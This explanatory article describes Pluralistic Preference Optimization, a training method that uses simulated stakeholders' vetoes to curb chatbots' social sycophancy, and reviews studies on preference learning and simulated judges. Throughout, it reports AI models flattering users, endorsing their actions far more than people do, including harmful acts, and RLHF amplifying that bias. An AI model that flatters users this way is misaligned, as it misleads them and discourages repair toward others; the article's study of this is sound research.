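# Pluralistic preference optimisation: training a language model to prefer responses acceptable to everyone affected

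## Background: learning from preferences, and why the user's approval misleads

Pluralistic Preference Optimization (PlurPO) is a method for training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give personal advice that the other people in the user's situation could also accept. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in October 2026 as a remedy for flattery. When people describe a quarrel, chatbots are far more likely than another person to tell them they acted well. In one survey the paper cites, nearly half of adults under 30 said they had used AI for relationship advice. PlurPO keeps most of the standard method for training a chatbot but changes who judges the responses.

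### Training on comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the reply the user sees is sampled from that distribution. Developers first train the model to imitate a huge body of text, then adjust it to make good responses more likely, which requires some measure of "good". People find it hard to score a response out of a hundred but much easier to choose between two, so developers show a judge one prompt with two responses and record the choice.

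The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores. Each response has a score r, and the chance that the judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. A developer fits the formula by finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. A score therefore doesn't show whether a response is acceptable, and the less bad of two bad responses still gets the higher score.

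A model can be trained on comparisons in two ways. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict the score of any response. It then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. PlurPO uses a variant of DPO.

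The result of preference learning depends on who chose between the responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges behind two well-known collections. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, real users vote. Single-rater preference learning treats all these choices as if they came from one judge in the user's position, so it leaves out the preferences of other people involved, such as a sister or flatmate the user is complaining about.

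### Advice without an answer key

When a user says that Nice is the capital of France, a developer can look up the right answer and grade the model's response against it. This independently known answer is called a ground-truth label. Personal conflicts rarely have one, because the model has only one person's account, reasonable people disagree about what was fair, and the consequences of the advice appear only after the conversation ends. Researchers can use verdicts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole as a substitute. People there describe a conflict, and readers judge whether the poster was at fault. But those verdicts reflect the norms of one online community, and a new conflict that a user describes to the model has no verdict.

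*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) defines social sycophancy as a model's affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image beyond what is warranted. This kind of flattery can be hard to spot because it can occur even when the model contradicts the user. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it flatters the user by disagreeing.

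In *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for social sycophancy, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a way to show that a model affirms too much even when no one knows the right answer. They took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster not to be at fault, had a language model retell each one from the other party's side, and asked chatbots for a verdict on both tellings. On average, the chatbots cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. Even someone who rejects Reddit's morals can see that such a model is following the narrator rather than a standard of its own.

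The other approach is to compare models with people, usually by their action endorsement rate. This is the number of responses that explicitly endorse the user's action, divided by the number that explicitly endorse or criticise it. Suppose a model answers ten questions. Four responses explicitly endorse what the user did, one explicitly criticises it, and five are neutral or approve only by implication. The rate is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, because the calculation excludes the other five.

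The measure leaves some responses out for a practical reason. In the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), two people sorting responses into four labels agreed only 49% of the time, but they agreed 84% of the time on whether a response was endorsing or not endorsing. The exclusions remove most of the data. Among human replies to general advice questions, 369 endorsed the asker's action, 574 did not, and 2,046 were not counted, so the endorsement rate was 39% (369 / 943). For OpenAI's GPT-5, it was 91% (1,186 / 1,305).

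So the rate measures the direction of only those responses that take a side, and a model can change its rate by becoming blunter or vaguer. When the same researchers instead divided explicit endorsements by all responses, nine of the eleven models still endorsed more often than people did, but Mistral-7B and Qwen endorsed less often.

### What flattering advice does to people

The *Science* study tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. On average they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure is best read as percentage points, because on general advice questions the models affirmed the user about 87% of the time and humans 39%, a gap of 48 points. The models sided with Reddit posters in 51% of cases where readers had ruled against the poster. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing something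 harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where the crowd had blamed the narrator, and read one reply that either took the narrator's side or did not. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. Afterwards everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

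| Experiment | People | Set-up | Belief in being right, flattering against unflattering | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Imagined dispute; reply in a warm or a machine-like style | +62% | −28% |
| 2b | 801 | Imagined dispute; reply attributed to a person or to an AI | +43% | −21% |
| 3 | 800 | Own past conflict; live chat of eight turns | +25% | −10% |

Neither the warmth of the style nor the supposed author significantly affected these two outcomes. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read an unflattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

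Participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. A developer who trains on ratings like these rewards replies that make an apology less likely.

The part of the same study most relevant to PlurPO is an exploratory analysis in which flattering replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build on a similar diagnosis, arguing that models flatter partly because training centres on the user and leaves out everyone else the user's next step will affect.

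The experiments, however, included no neutral adviser and no group that went without advice. In the live chat, the unflattering model had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The 10% drop in willingness to repair is therefore the difference between the effects of an approving adviser and a disapproving one, not a measure of how far an ordinary chatbot moves someone from the view they would have reached alone. No crowd had judged the conflicts in the live chat either, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

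Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without AI, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a pool of 30 economic tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chat than without it. A chatbot instructed to flatter more removed nearly all of that convergence, so flattery did push people apart, but its effect was weaker than that of the useful information that came with it.

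The participants also rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. This need not contradict the *Science* result, because the *Science* experiments compared approval with disapproval, while this study compared approval with still more approval. Together they suggest that users reward flattery up to a point, which current chatbots may already have reached. The *Science* experiments are more relevant to quarrels, because dividing a sum of money with a stranger is very different from deciding whether to ring one's brother.

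### How training enlarges a small bias

People's preference for flattering replies does not fully explain why models flatter so much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the steps from that preference to the models' behaviour. The paper considers a user who signals a false belief and a response that either agrees with the user or corrects them. The algebra uses only whether the response sides with the user, so it also applies to a quarrel, with "endorses the user's action" in place of "agrees".

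Only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can shift the score of agreement relative to correction. If judges pick the agreeing response with probability p, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead in score equal to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). At 55%, the lead is 0.20. If the average lead over all mixed pairs is positive, the learned scores favour agreement. This result is exact when the judges' choices fit the formula, and it still holds when the fit is poor, as long as the bias is large compared with the error.

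Even when agreeing responses win most comparisons, the scores can favour correction, because rare, emphatic rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose there are ten mixed pairs. The agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine of them and 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is outrageous. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the scores tilt towards correction.

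In its ideal form, training against a reward model multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(s × score), then rescales the results to sum to one. The pressure, s, sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the judges are again the 55% judges, the untrained model sides with the user half the time, and every response that sides with the user scores 0.20 higher than every response that does not. With the judges' preferences unchanged, the trained model sides with the user 55% of the time at s = 1, the same rate as the judges, 73% at s = 5, and 88% at s = 10.

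How far the model moves also depends on how divided its verdicts were before training. If it gave nearly the same verdict every time, whatever the user said, there is little to amplify. Where the scores favour correction, more pressure brings more correction instead.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. For each factual question with a user's mistaken hint attached, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed had the higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot draft several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of drafts grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward models favoured agreement and fell on the others,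 as the theory predicts. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the test used trivia questions rather than quarrels, so its numbers do not transfer to quarrels, though the direction of the effect plausibly does.

Their proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever a response agrees with a user whose stance is false. A developer can list the false stances for trivia, but nobody has such a list for quarrels. Penalising every endorsement would also penalise the model for supporting people who were in the right, so quarrels need a different method.

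The comparisons themselves favour validation and agreement, but the bias is small and varies between datasets. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues looked at advice questions from three preference datasets and found emotional validation in 38% of the preferred responses and 33% of the rejected ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, graded how agreeable the responses were in three larger datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the more agreeable response often won when the user had a valid point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators just like being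 agreed with.

Their breakdown by subject is less reassuring for personal advice. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the margin in favour of the more agreeable response was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the bias would be worst under this arrangement, because people who hold a mistaken view tend to prefer the reply that shares it. The results fit the conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to prove it.

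### Newer models

The chatbots in the *Science* study date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages of their experiment to 102 models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026 (GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, and Gemini 3.6 Flash). All 102 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. However, Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments about economic choices, so their figures cannot be used to update the comparison of 87% with 39%.

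Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave Reddit conflicts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both through the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The apps were generally more sycophantic, so most published tests may understate what the public sees. DeepSeek was an exception: it told both narrators of the same conflict that they were not at fault in 43% of pairs in the app and 82% through the programming interface. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, scored 65% in *ELEPHANT*, so newer models are not reliably less flattering.

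### The idea of PlurPO

In PlurPO, a frozen copy of the model lists the people whom the user's next step would affect. It then judges whether a candidate response is acceptable from the point of view of each of these people and of the user. Each preference pair consists of a preferred response that all these simulated judges accept and a rejected response that at least one of them vetoes. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to give advice that everyone could accept, and it requires no ground-truth labels or stronger teacher model.

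## Choosing the stakeholders and drafting candidate responses

In each round of PlurPO, a frozen copy of the model, called the supervisor model, first lists the people affected. The trained model then writes ten candidate responses to the user's prompt. Anyone missing from the list has no veto, and the judges can accept only a response that the model has drafted.

### Ten people cut to three

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the first step with an overworked researcher who asks whether to let an AI write their conference reviews. Academic conferences rely on researchers to assess each other's papers, and an area chair oversees the reviews. The supervisor proposes ten stakeholders, including the papers' authors and the user's advisor, partner and parents. It then selects three as the most relevant: the papers' authors, the area chair and the partner. The user joins them as a fourth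 judge when voting begins.

One reason to use only four judges is that it requires fewer verdicts. Ten drafts need 40 verdicts per prompt with four judges, but 110 with all ten stakeholders and the user. Over 1,000 training prompts and three rounds, that is 120,000 verdicts instead of 330,000.

The other reason Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give is that a long list may contain too many people from one group. Five colleagues would outvote one partner in a majority vote, but under the unanimity rule, five people who always agree have no more power than one. However, simulated verdicts are noisy, so every extra judge adds a chance of a mistaken veto. If each judge wrongly vetoes a good response 10% of the time, independently of the others, a panel of four blocks that response 34% of the time and a panel of eleven 69% of the time.

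In the example, the supervisor drops the advisor and the parents. Under a veto rule, dropping someone matters only if that person would have vetoed a response that everyone else accepted. The advisor would presumably object to AI-written reviews for much the same reasons as the area chair, so dropping the advisor changes little. Keeping the partner may matter more, because a partner who sees how tired the user is has a reason to object to a scolding reply. If the supervisor had kept the advisor instead, only the user would have had that reason.

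Readers of the published papers also depend on honest reviewing, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name only five of the ten stakeholders, so it is unclear whether the supervisor included these readers. They also report no results for panels of other sizes, so the choice of three rests only on the arguments about cost and balance.

### People the user never mentions

The user doesn't mention any of the three people on this panel. The paper authors and the area chair are safe inferences, because every conference review involves both. The partner is a guess, because the user mentions a personal life but not a relationship. If the user is single, the supervisor could reject a response because a partner the user doesn't have would object to it.

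Short prompts require more guessing. In one test prompt, a user admits to not really loving their girlfriend and to having cheated on her the previous weekend. The prompt mentions the girlfriend and implies one other person, the one the user cheated with. To fill a third place, the supervisor has to guess based on who usually appears in such stories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that the simulation may reflect the model's stereotypes and cultural biases. These can affect who is chosen as well as how that person votes. A model trained mostly on text about small households may leave out the uncle or grandmother whose opinion would settle the matter in a large one.

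The supervisor also can't identify people the prompt doesn't hint at. If a user complains about a noisy flatmate without mentioning the flatmate's baby, the supervisor has no reason to list the baby. A human adviser might ask who else lives there, but PlurPO builds its panel from the prompt alone.

Software designers have a similar problem with indirect stakeholders, people who never use a system but are affected by it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps doctors take notes, which affects patients, their families, insurers and hospital administrators. Listing everyone can seem intractable, so the paper recommends identifying the most consequential stakeholders early and involving them throughout the design. PlurPO identifies these stakeholders early but simulates them instead of involving them, so the real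 people never get to correct the simulation.

### How well models list the people affected

Language models often overlook some of the people a decision affects unless the prompt asks about them. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, gave 100 everyday moral dilemmas to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. When the models were told only to think step by step, 15 to 31% of their answers, depending on the model, named at most one person or group with a stake in the outcome. A longer instruction, which included listing the stakeholders and what each stood to lose, reduced this to about 1% or less.

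In one dilemma, a project manager has to cope with a colleague's serious illness. The ordinary answer mentioned only "the team member". The answer to the longer instruction covered six parties, including the rest of the team, the customers and a senior sponsor, and it called the sick colleague Maya. The test counted the parties an answer named without checking whether they were the right ones, so an invented stakeholder would have counted as much as a real one. Answers to the longer instruction were also five to seven times as long as the ordinary ones. For the two Anthropic models, the increase in stakeholders disappeared once Cooper and Velásquez adjusted for length.

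PlurPO's supervisor is explicitly told to list people, so it should avoid the worst of this neglect. An instruction in the user's prompt improves advice less than the full method does. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added a sentence asking a model without PlurPO training to consider the stakeholders and respond objectively, its action endorsement rate fell from 83% to 68% on general advice questions and from 52% to 13% on statements of harmful intent. A model trained with the full method reached 49% and 3%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from naming the stakeholders, because the full method also adds votes and training.

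Lists can also vary between attempts. *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025) compared 25 ChatGPT runs with a reference list of stakeholders in a NASA mission. The average run identified about seven correctly, but only two stakeholders appeared in every run. Many of the surplus entries were parts of one stakeholder, Mission Operations. PlurPO's cut is meant to prevent this kind of crowding. ChatGPT also left out environmental factors and external systems every time, even though the prompt said they counted, but this matters less for PlurPO, which looks only for individuals. The instability is a reason to run the supervisor several times on the same prompt and compare the panels. It is not an estimate of how often they will differ, because the study used a space mission rather than a quarrel and chatbots have changed a good deal since it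 appeared.

Models can also identify people whom a human group has missed. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that listened to a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and spoke for relevant people who were absent. Participants said it raised valuable perspectives they had not considered, though some of its contributions were too general. This is encouraging for PlurPO, but none of these studies asked people and models to list those affected by the same personal conflict, so we don't know whether people or models would leave out more of them.

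Such a comparison would need carefully chosen stories. Many Reddit posts introduce every character, which leaves the model little to discover, while the question about conference reviews introduces none. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which compares six language models with non-philosophers, raises a similar concern that a model may appear more or less competent when the test story points out the morally relevant features.

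A simple check for over-represented groups in the panels can also mislead. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark that compares model-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones, originally divided each group's share of matched claims by its share of all comments, so that a score of 1 would mean no favouritism. But comments from labour groups were concentrated on regulations with few comments, where any claim was more likely to be matched. Labour still scored 2.75 after the researchers shuffled the group labels at random. To check whether PlurPO favours partners over colleagues, a developer should therefore compare its panels with random draws of three from the same lists of ten.

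### How alignment changes who comes first

The supervisor is normally a chat model already trained towards certain values, and that training can change which stakeholders it prioritises. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) measured this change in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by comparing the versions before and after instruction and alignment training. The title refers to the range of recommendations a model can still produce after alignment.

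Park wrote eight business decisions, each with one-line requests from shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and advocates of sustainability. In a decision about cutting costs, for instance, shareholders want aggressive cuts and employees want no layoffs. Each version of the model ranked the five stakeholders 50 times per decision, or 400 times in all, and Park shuffled the order in which the stakeholders appeared.

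| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Average rank of shareholders | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Average rank of customers | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Imbalance | 0.316 | 0.300 |

Park gave five points to the stakeholder ranked first, four to the second and so on, then converted the points into shares that sum to one. The imbalance is the sum of the absolute differences between each stakeholder's average share and an equal share of 0.2. It is 0 if all five do equally well on average, and 0.4 if the model produces the same ranking every time. Alignment changed which stakeholder the model favoured most, but only slightly reduced the imbalance.

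In PlurPO, such a shift could change who is on the panel. The panel has three places, so shareholders would have gone from near-certain members to borderline ones, and a stakeholder who slips from third to fourth loses the veto. Two developers could run the same procedure on the same prompts and train on different people's objections only because their supervisors came from different companies.

Rewording the supervisor's instructions might not fully correct this. In another of Park's experiments, the two versions of the model chose between a cautious and a more profitable option in 20 dilemmas, and Park then added pressure from shareholders, a crisis or competitors. Where the model had first chosen the cautious option, the pressure reversed its choice in 20 of 30 cases before alignment but only 5 of 57 afterwards. However, Park did not test whether similar pressure would change the stakeholder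 rankings.

The ranking experiment shows that which stakeholders count as "most relevant" depends on the model as well as on the situation. However, it tested only one pair of models, covered only business decisions, and gave the models a ready-made list of stakeholders. It included no human rankings, so it can't show which version ranked the stakeholders more sensibly.

### Why ten ordinary drafts would give nothing to compare

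The supervisor first classifies each draft as endorsing the user or pushing back, and each judge then decides whether that stance is acceptable. Ten drafts with the same stance therefore tend to get the same verdicts, which leaves no accepted response to pair with a vetoed one.

Ordinary drafts mostly take the same stance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Their figures imply that before training, about 95 of every 1,000 responses to general advice questions explicitly endorsed what the user did and about 20 challenged it. Most of the rest endorsed it implicitly. If every draft had the same 2% chance of challenging the user, a set of ten would contain no challenge for 82% of prompts. The true share is probably higher, because challenges are likely to cluster on the prompts where the user is most obviously in the wrong. Drawing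 a hundred drafts per prompt would produce more challenges but take ten times the compute.

### Three sources of drafts

PlurPO instead has the trained model write its ten drafts in three ways. Some are plain samples, written from the user's prompt with no further instructions. For the overworked researcher, a plain sample might begin "Sounds like you need to prioritize self-care."

The model writes other candidate responses from the viewpoint of each stakeholder on the panel. A draft written from the viewpoint of a paper's author might include the question, "Don't you owe it to your fellow researchers to read their work?" Leaving a stakeholder off the panel therefore removes both their veto and the response written from their viewpoint.

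The remaining drafts come from perspective shift, in which the model retells the user's post from another point of view and then answers the retelling. Cheng and colleagues tried this in *ELEPHANT* by rewriting prompts in the third person, so that "I told my sister she was selfish" might become "A woman told her sister she was selfish". This removes the first-person narrator the model might otherwise flatter. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that a prompt's perspective and expressed certainty affect how sycophantic the response is.

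Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the rewriting in one place as a change to another person's point of view and elsewhere as a change to the third person. The difference matters when rebuilding the method because a retelling in the sister's voice makes her the narrator, and models tend to favour the narrator. The resulting draft might challenge the original user only because it flatters the sister.

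Perspective shift had mixed results in *ELEPHANT* when used alone as a remedy, and the PlurPO experiments include it as a competing method. The requirements are lower when it is used to generate drafts, because it only needs to produce an occasional response that differs from the plain samples, and the judges can veto the bad ones.

By default, two of the ten drafts come from perspective shift. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not say how the other eight are divided. Each of the three stakeholders supplies at least one, so at most five are plain samples. Anyone reproducing the experiment has to choose the exact division.

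The model gets the special instructions only while drafting. Training then pairs each draft with the user's original prompt, so the model learns to give without the instructions the kind of response it first gave when told to take someone else's side. It can also pick up the stakeholder's voice along with their judgement, which is a likely source of role confusion.

Even with three sources, most drafts side with the user. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly sampled 500 responses from each round's training data. In the first round, 394 endorsed the user and 43 challenged them. Challenges rose to 80 in the second round and 118 in the third, as the trained model challenged users more often. At the first round's rate, a set of ten drafts contains slightly less than one challenge on average, so many prompts will still have none.

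Varied drafts did not reduce sycophancy without the stakeholders' votes. In one comparison, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the drafting procedure but had the model choose the response it preferred from random pairs of drafts. After training on those choices, its endorsement rate on general advice questions rose from 83% to 89%.

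## Collecting the simulated votes, and how far to trust them

The supervisor model first classifies a draft as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then votes on that stance four times, once as each stakeholder and once as the user. Each vote either accepts or vetoes the stance, and no judge ranks the drafts.

In the example about conference reviews, the draft recommending self-care counts as an endorsement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the simulated user might accept it while the area chair and the paper authors veto it. All four judges might accept the draft that asks whether the user owes it to fellow researchers to read their work.

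### What the judges vote on

The judges vote on which side a response takes and hardly at all on how good the advice is. Suppose two drafts both tell the researcher not to hand the reviews to an AI. One suggests asking the area chair for a lighter load. The other calls the researcher lazy and cites a conference rule that doesn't exist. A judge who considers only the stance gives both drafts the same verdict. If the judge accepts them, either can serve as the preferred response, and choosing the second would train the model to produce similar wording, including the invented rule.

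Two labels are also too few for many responses to a quarrel. "You had every reason to be angry, but you shouldn't have read her messages" supports a feeling and criticises an act. Other responses ask a question or set out options. The model that scores responses in the PlurPO tests has separate labels for implicit endorsement and neutrality, but at the voting stage the supervisor has to give every draft one of the two labels. If it mislabels a draft, all four judges vote on a stance the draft doesn't take.

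The paper does not make clear whether the judges also read the draft itself. In the main description, each judge decides whether the "classified endorsement or critique" is acceptable, which suggests that only the label counts. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also publish instructions for adapting PlurPO to other models. These mention judges that mistake helping someone cope with a problem for endorsing the problem, which is easier to do when they can read the full text.

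The same instructions describe a judge as checking whether a reply's stance "matches their own", which is stricter than asking whether it is acceptable. A sister who thinks the user was wrong might still accept a reply that gently takes the user's side. Anyone rerunning the method should therefore read the voting prompts, which are in simulated_stakeholders.py according to the instructions, before interpreting the votes.

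If the label alone decides the vote, a prompt can produce a preference pair only when all four judges accept one stance and at least one vetoes the other. A quarrel produces no pair if the simulated user accepts only support and the simulated sister accepts only criticism, because one or the other vetoes each draft. The training pairs would then come from easier cases, where the simulated user accepts criticism or nobody else minds what the user did.

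That makes the user's own vote important. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe PlurPO as putting the user first as long as the advice avoids harming others. Without the user's veto, a panel of people the user is complaining about could accept any amount of criticism of the user. But a simulated user who always defends themselves vetoes the responses the method is meant to find. The instructions recommend dropping this vote if it blocks nearly every reply that pushes back. The main experiments keep it, and the paper reports whether anyone vetoed a draft, but not who. A developer can find out who did by logging each judge's verdicts separately, which requires no extra resources.

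### Do the judges simply veto approval?

The panel might indirectly train the model to criticise, if the stakeholders veto whatever supports the user and accept whatever doesn't. To check this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used their samples of 500 drafts per round, in which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had already identified explicit challenges and endorsements. They counted how many of each had received at least one veto.

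| Round | Challenging drafts | Veto rate | Endorsing drafts | Veto rate | Share of challenges in the pool | Share of challenges among accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 83.7% | 394 | 84.8% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 80.0% | 357 | 82.4% | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 118 | 67.8% | 306 | 74.8% | 28% | 33% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. In the first round, the judges accepted 7 of the 43 challenging drafts and 60 of the 394 endorsing ones, so challenges made up 7 of 67 accepted drafts, or 10%, the same share as in the pool. In the third round, they accepted 38 challenges and 77 endorsements, so challenges made up 33% of accepted drafts, compared with 28% of the pool. This small difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two veto rates overlap (59 to 76% for challenges and 70 to 79% for endorsements).

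So the judges object to criticism of the user about as readily as to approval. The totals can be high without each judge being harsh. If four judges vetoed drafts independently and at the same rate, each would have to veto only 38% of drafts for 85% to receive at least one veto.

One sentence in the paper contradicts this reading. According to it, the judges are about as likely to *accept* a challenge as to veto an endorsement. If that were right, they would accept 84% of challenges and veto 85% of endorsements, and the sceptic would have a strong case. But the table's headings and caption both refer to vetoes of challenges, and the training results fit them better. The model's endorsement rate was 83% both before training and after the first round. It would probably have changed if the panel had accepted most challenges and few endorsements.

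The count of explicit endorsements is also oddly high, at 79% of the first round's sample, compared with only about 10% of the untrained model's ordinary responses to such questions. The special drafting instructions are unlikely to account for so large a difference, so the count probably includes implicit endorsements as well. If so, the table mostly shows how the judges treat mild approval, and they may veto outright praise more often.

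If the votes barely change the average mix of endorsing and challenging drafts, they can change the model only through differences between prompts, or through the way accepted and vetoed drafts are later paired. For example, 100 prompts might each have one endorsing and one challenging draft, with the user at fault in half of them. An accurate panel would veto the endorsing draft in those 50 cases and the challenging draft in the other 50. Both kinds of draft would have a veto rate of 50%, yet every pair would help the model learn to distinguish cases where the user is at fault from cases where they aren't.

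However, a panel that tossed a coin to decide which of the two drafts to veto would produce the same averages. The table shows that the judges don't always favour criticism, but not that they judge individual cases well. The experiment in which the model chose between drafts without simulating stakeholders doesn't settle this either, because the model's own preferences are not random. A better control, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report, would be to train on verdicts shuffled among the prompts. If the endorsement rate fell just as far, the fall wouldn't depend on what the simulated people thought of the drafts.

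### How well models imitate people

The accuracy of the votes on each prompt depends on how well the supervisor predicts what people would accept. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected no human votes for comparison, so the best available evidence comes from other attempts to simulate people.

The closest test is in *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which used PlurPO's default supervisor, Qwen3-8B, and the same kind of quarrel. The model received conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole and profiles of real commenters, each summarising up to 20 of the person's earlier comments. It had to write the comment each person would leave, and another language model scored from 0 to 100 how well the stance in the generated comment matched the real one. Qwen3-8B scored 38.8, or 42.7 when it reasoned step by step first. The scoring gives partial credit and subtracts points for unsupported additions,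 so 38.8 doesn't mean the model got the stance right 39% of the time.

PlurPO's judges have an easier task in one respect, since they only accept or veto, but they have much less information about the person they represent. The supervisor creates "the partner" from a single prompt written by someone else, with none of the partner's own earlier comments to draw on. The Reddit commenters were also onlookers, whereas a stakeholder has something to lose, and a model that can predict an onlooker's opinion may still misjudge how the injured party feels.

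In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), giving a language model detailed information about a person made its predictions of that person's answers only modestly more accurate. The researchers built "digital twins", language models that each received one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared them with the real people in 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20. For a yes-or-no question that splits both people and twins evenly, this means that a twin gives its person's answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

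That figure is less of a problem for PlurPO than it seems, because the correlation measures how well a twin captures what sets one person apart from others. A PlurPO judge can be useful without capturing those differences well. For example, it could recognise that most flatmates would object to a party the night before an exam, even if it couldn't tell one flatmate's views from another's. But that prediction may be wrong for the user's own flatmate.

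Models can also get the typical reaction wrong. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care System* (2025), the digital twins' answers about trust in health care clustered more tightly around the middle of the scale than real people's did. On two of the questions, the twins expressed less distrust than people by about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large difference. If PlurPO's judges were equally mild, they would accept advice that real people would reject. The judges' high veto rate doesn't suggest this, but a narrow spread of opinion would be a problem even with plenty of vetoes, because four simulated people who react in much the same way are closer to one judge than to four.

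### Stock characters

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether simulated people react to new information as real people do. The human data came from a 2019 event on national policy, where 526 American voters answered a survey, read balanced briefings, discussed the issues and answered the survey again. Wali and Tayyab described each voter to GPT-5.1 using 13 facts, such as party, age and income, and asked it 72 of the survey questions before and after giving it the same briefings. They also tested four other models, most on a smaller selection.

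None of the five models reproduced the real voters' change in attitude. On five questions about supporters of the opposing party, the real voters became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile. Hostility fell five to seven times as much among the simulated voters of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B as among the real voters, and it hardly changed among DeepSeek V3's simulated voters.

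Wali and Tayyab attribute this to "self-sycophancy", where a model conforms to its own stereotype of the person it is playing instead of reasoning from the information provided. When they named the party in each question, GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.24 points more hostile to the opposing party and 1.09 points less critical of their own, after reading the same briefing. They acknowledge that associations learned in training could produce the same pattern without the model separately looking up a stereotype, but the distinction matters little for PlurPO because the vote is the same either way.

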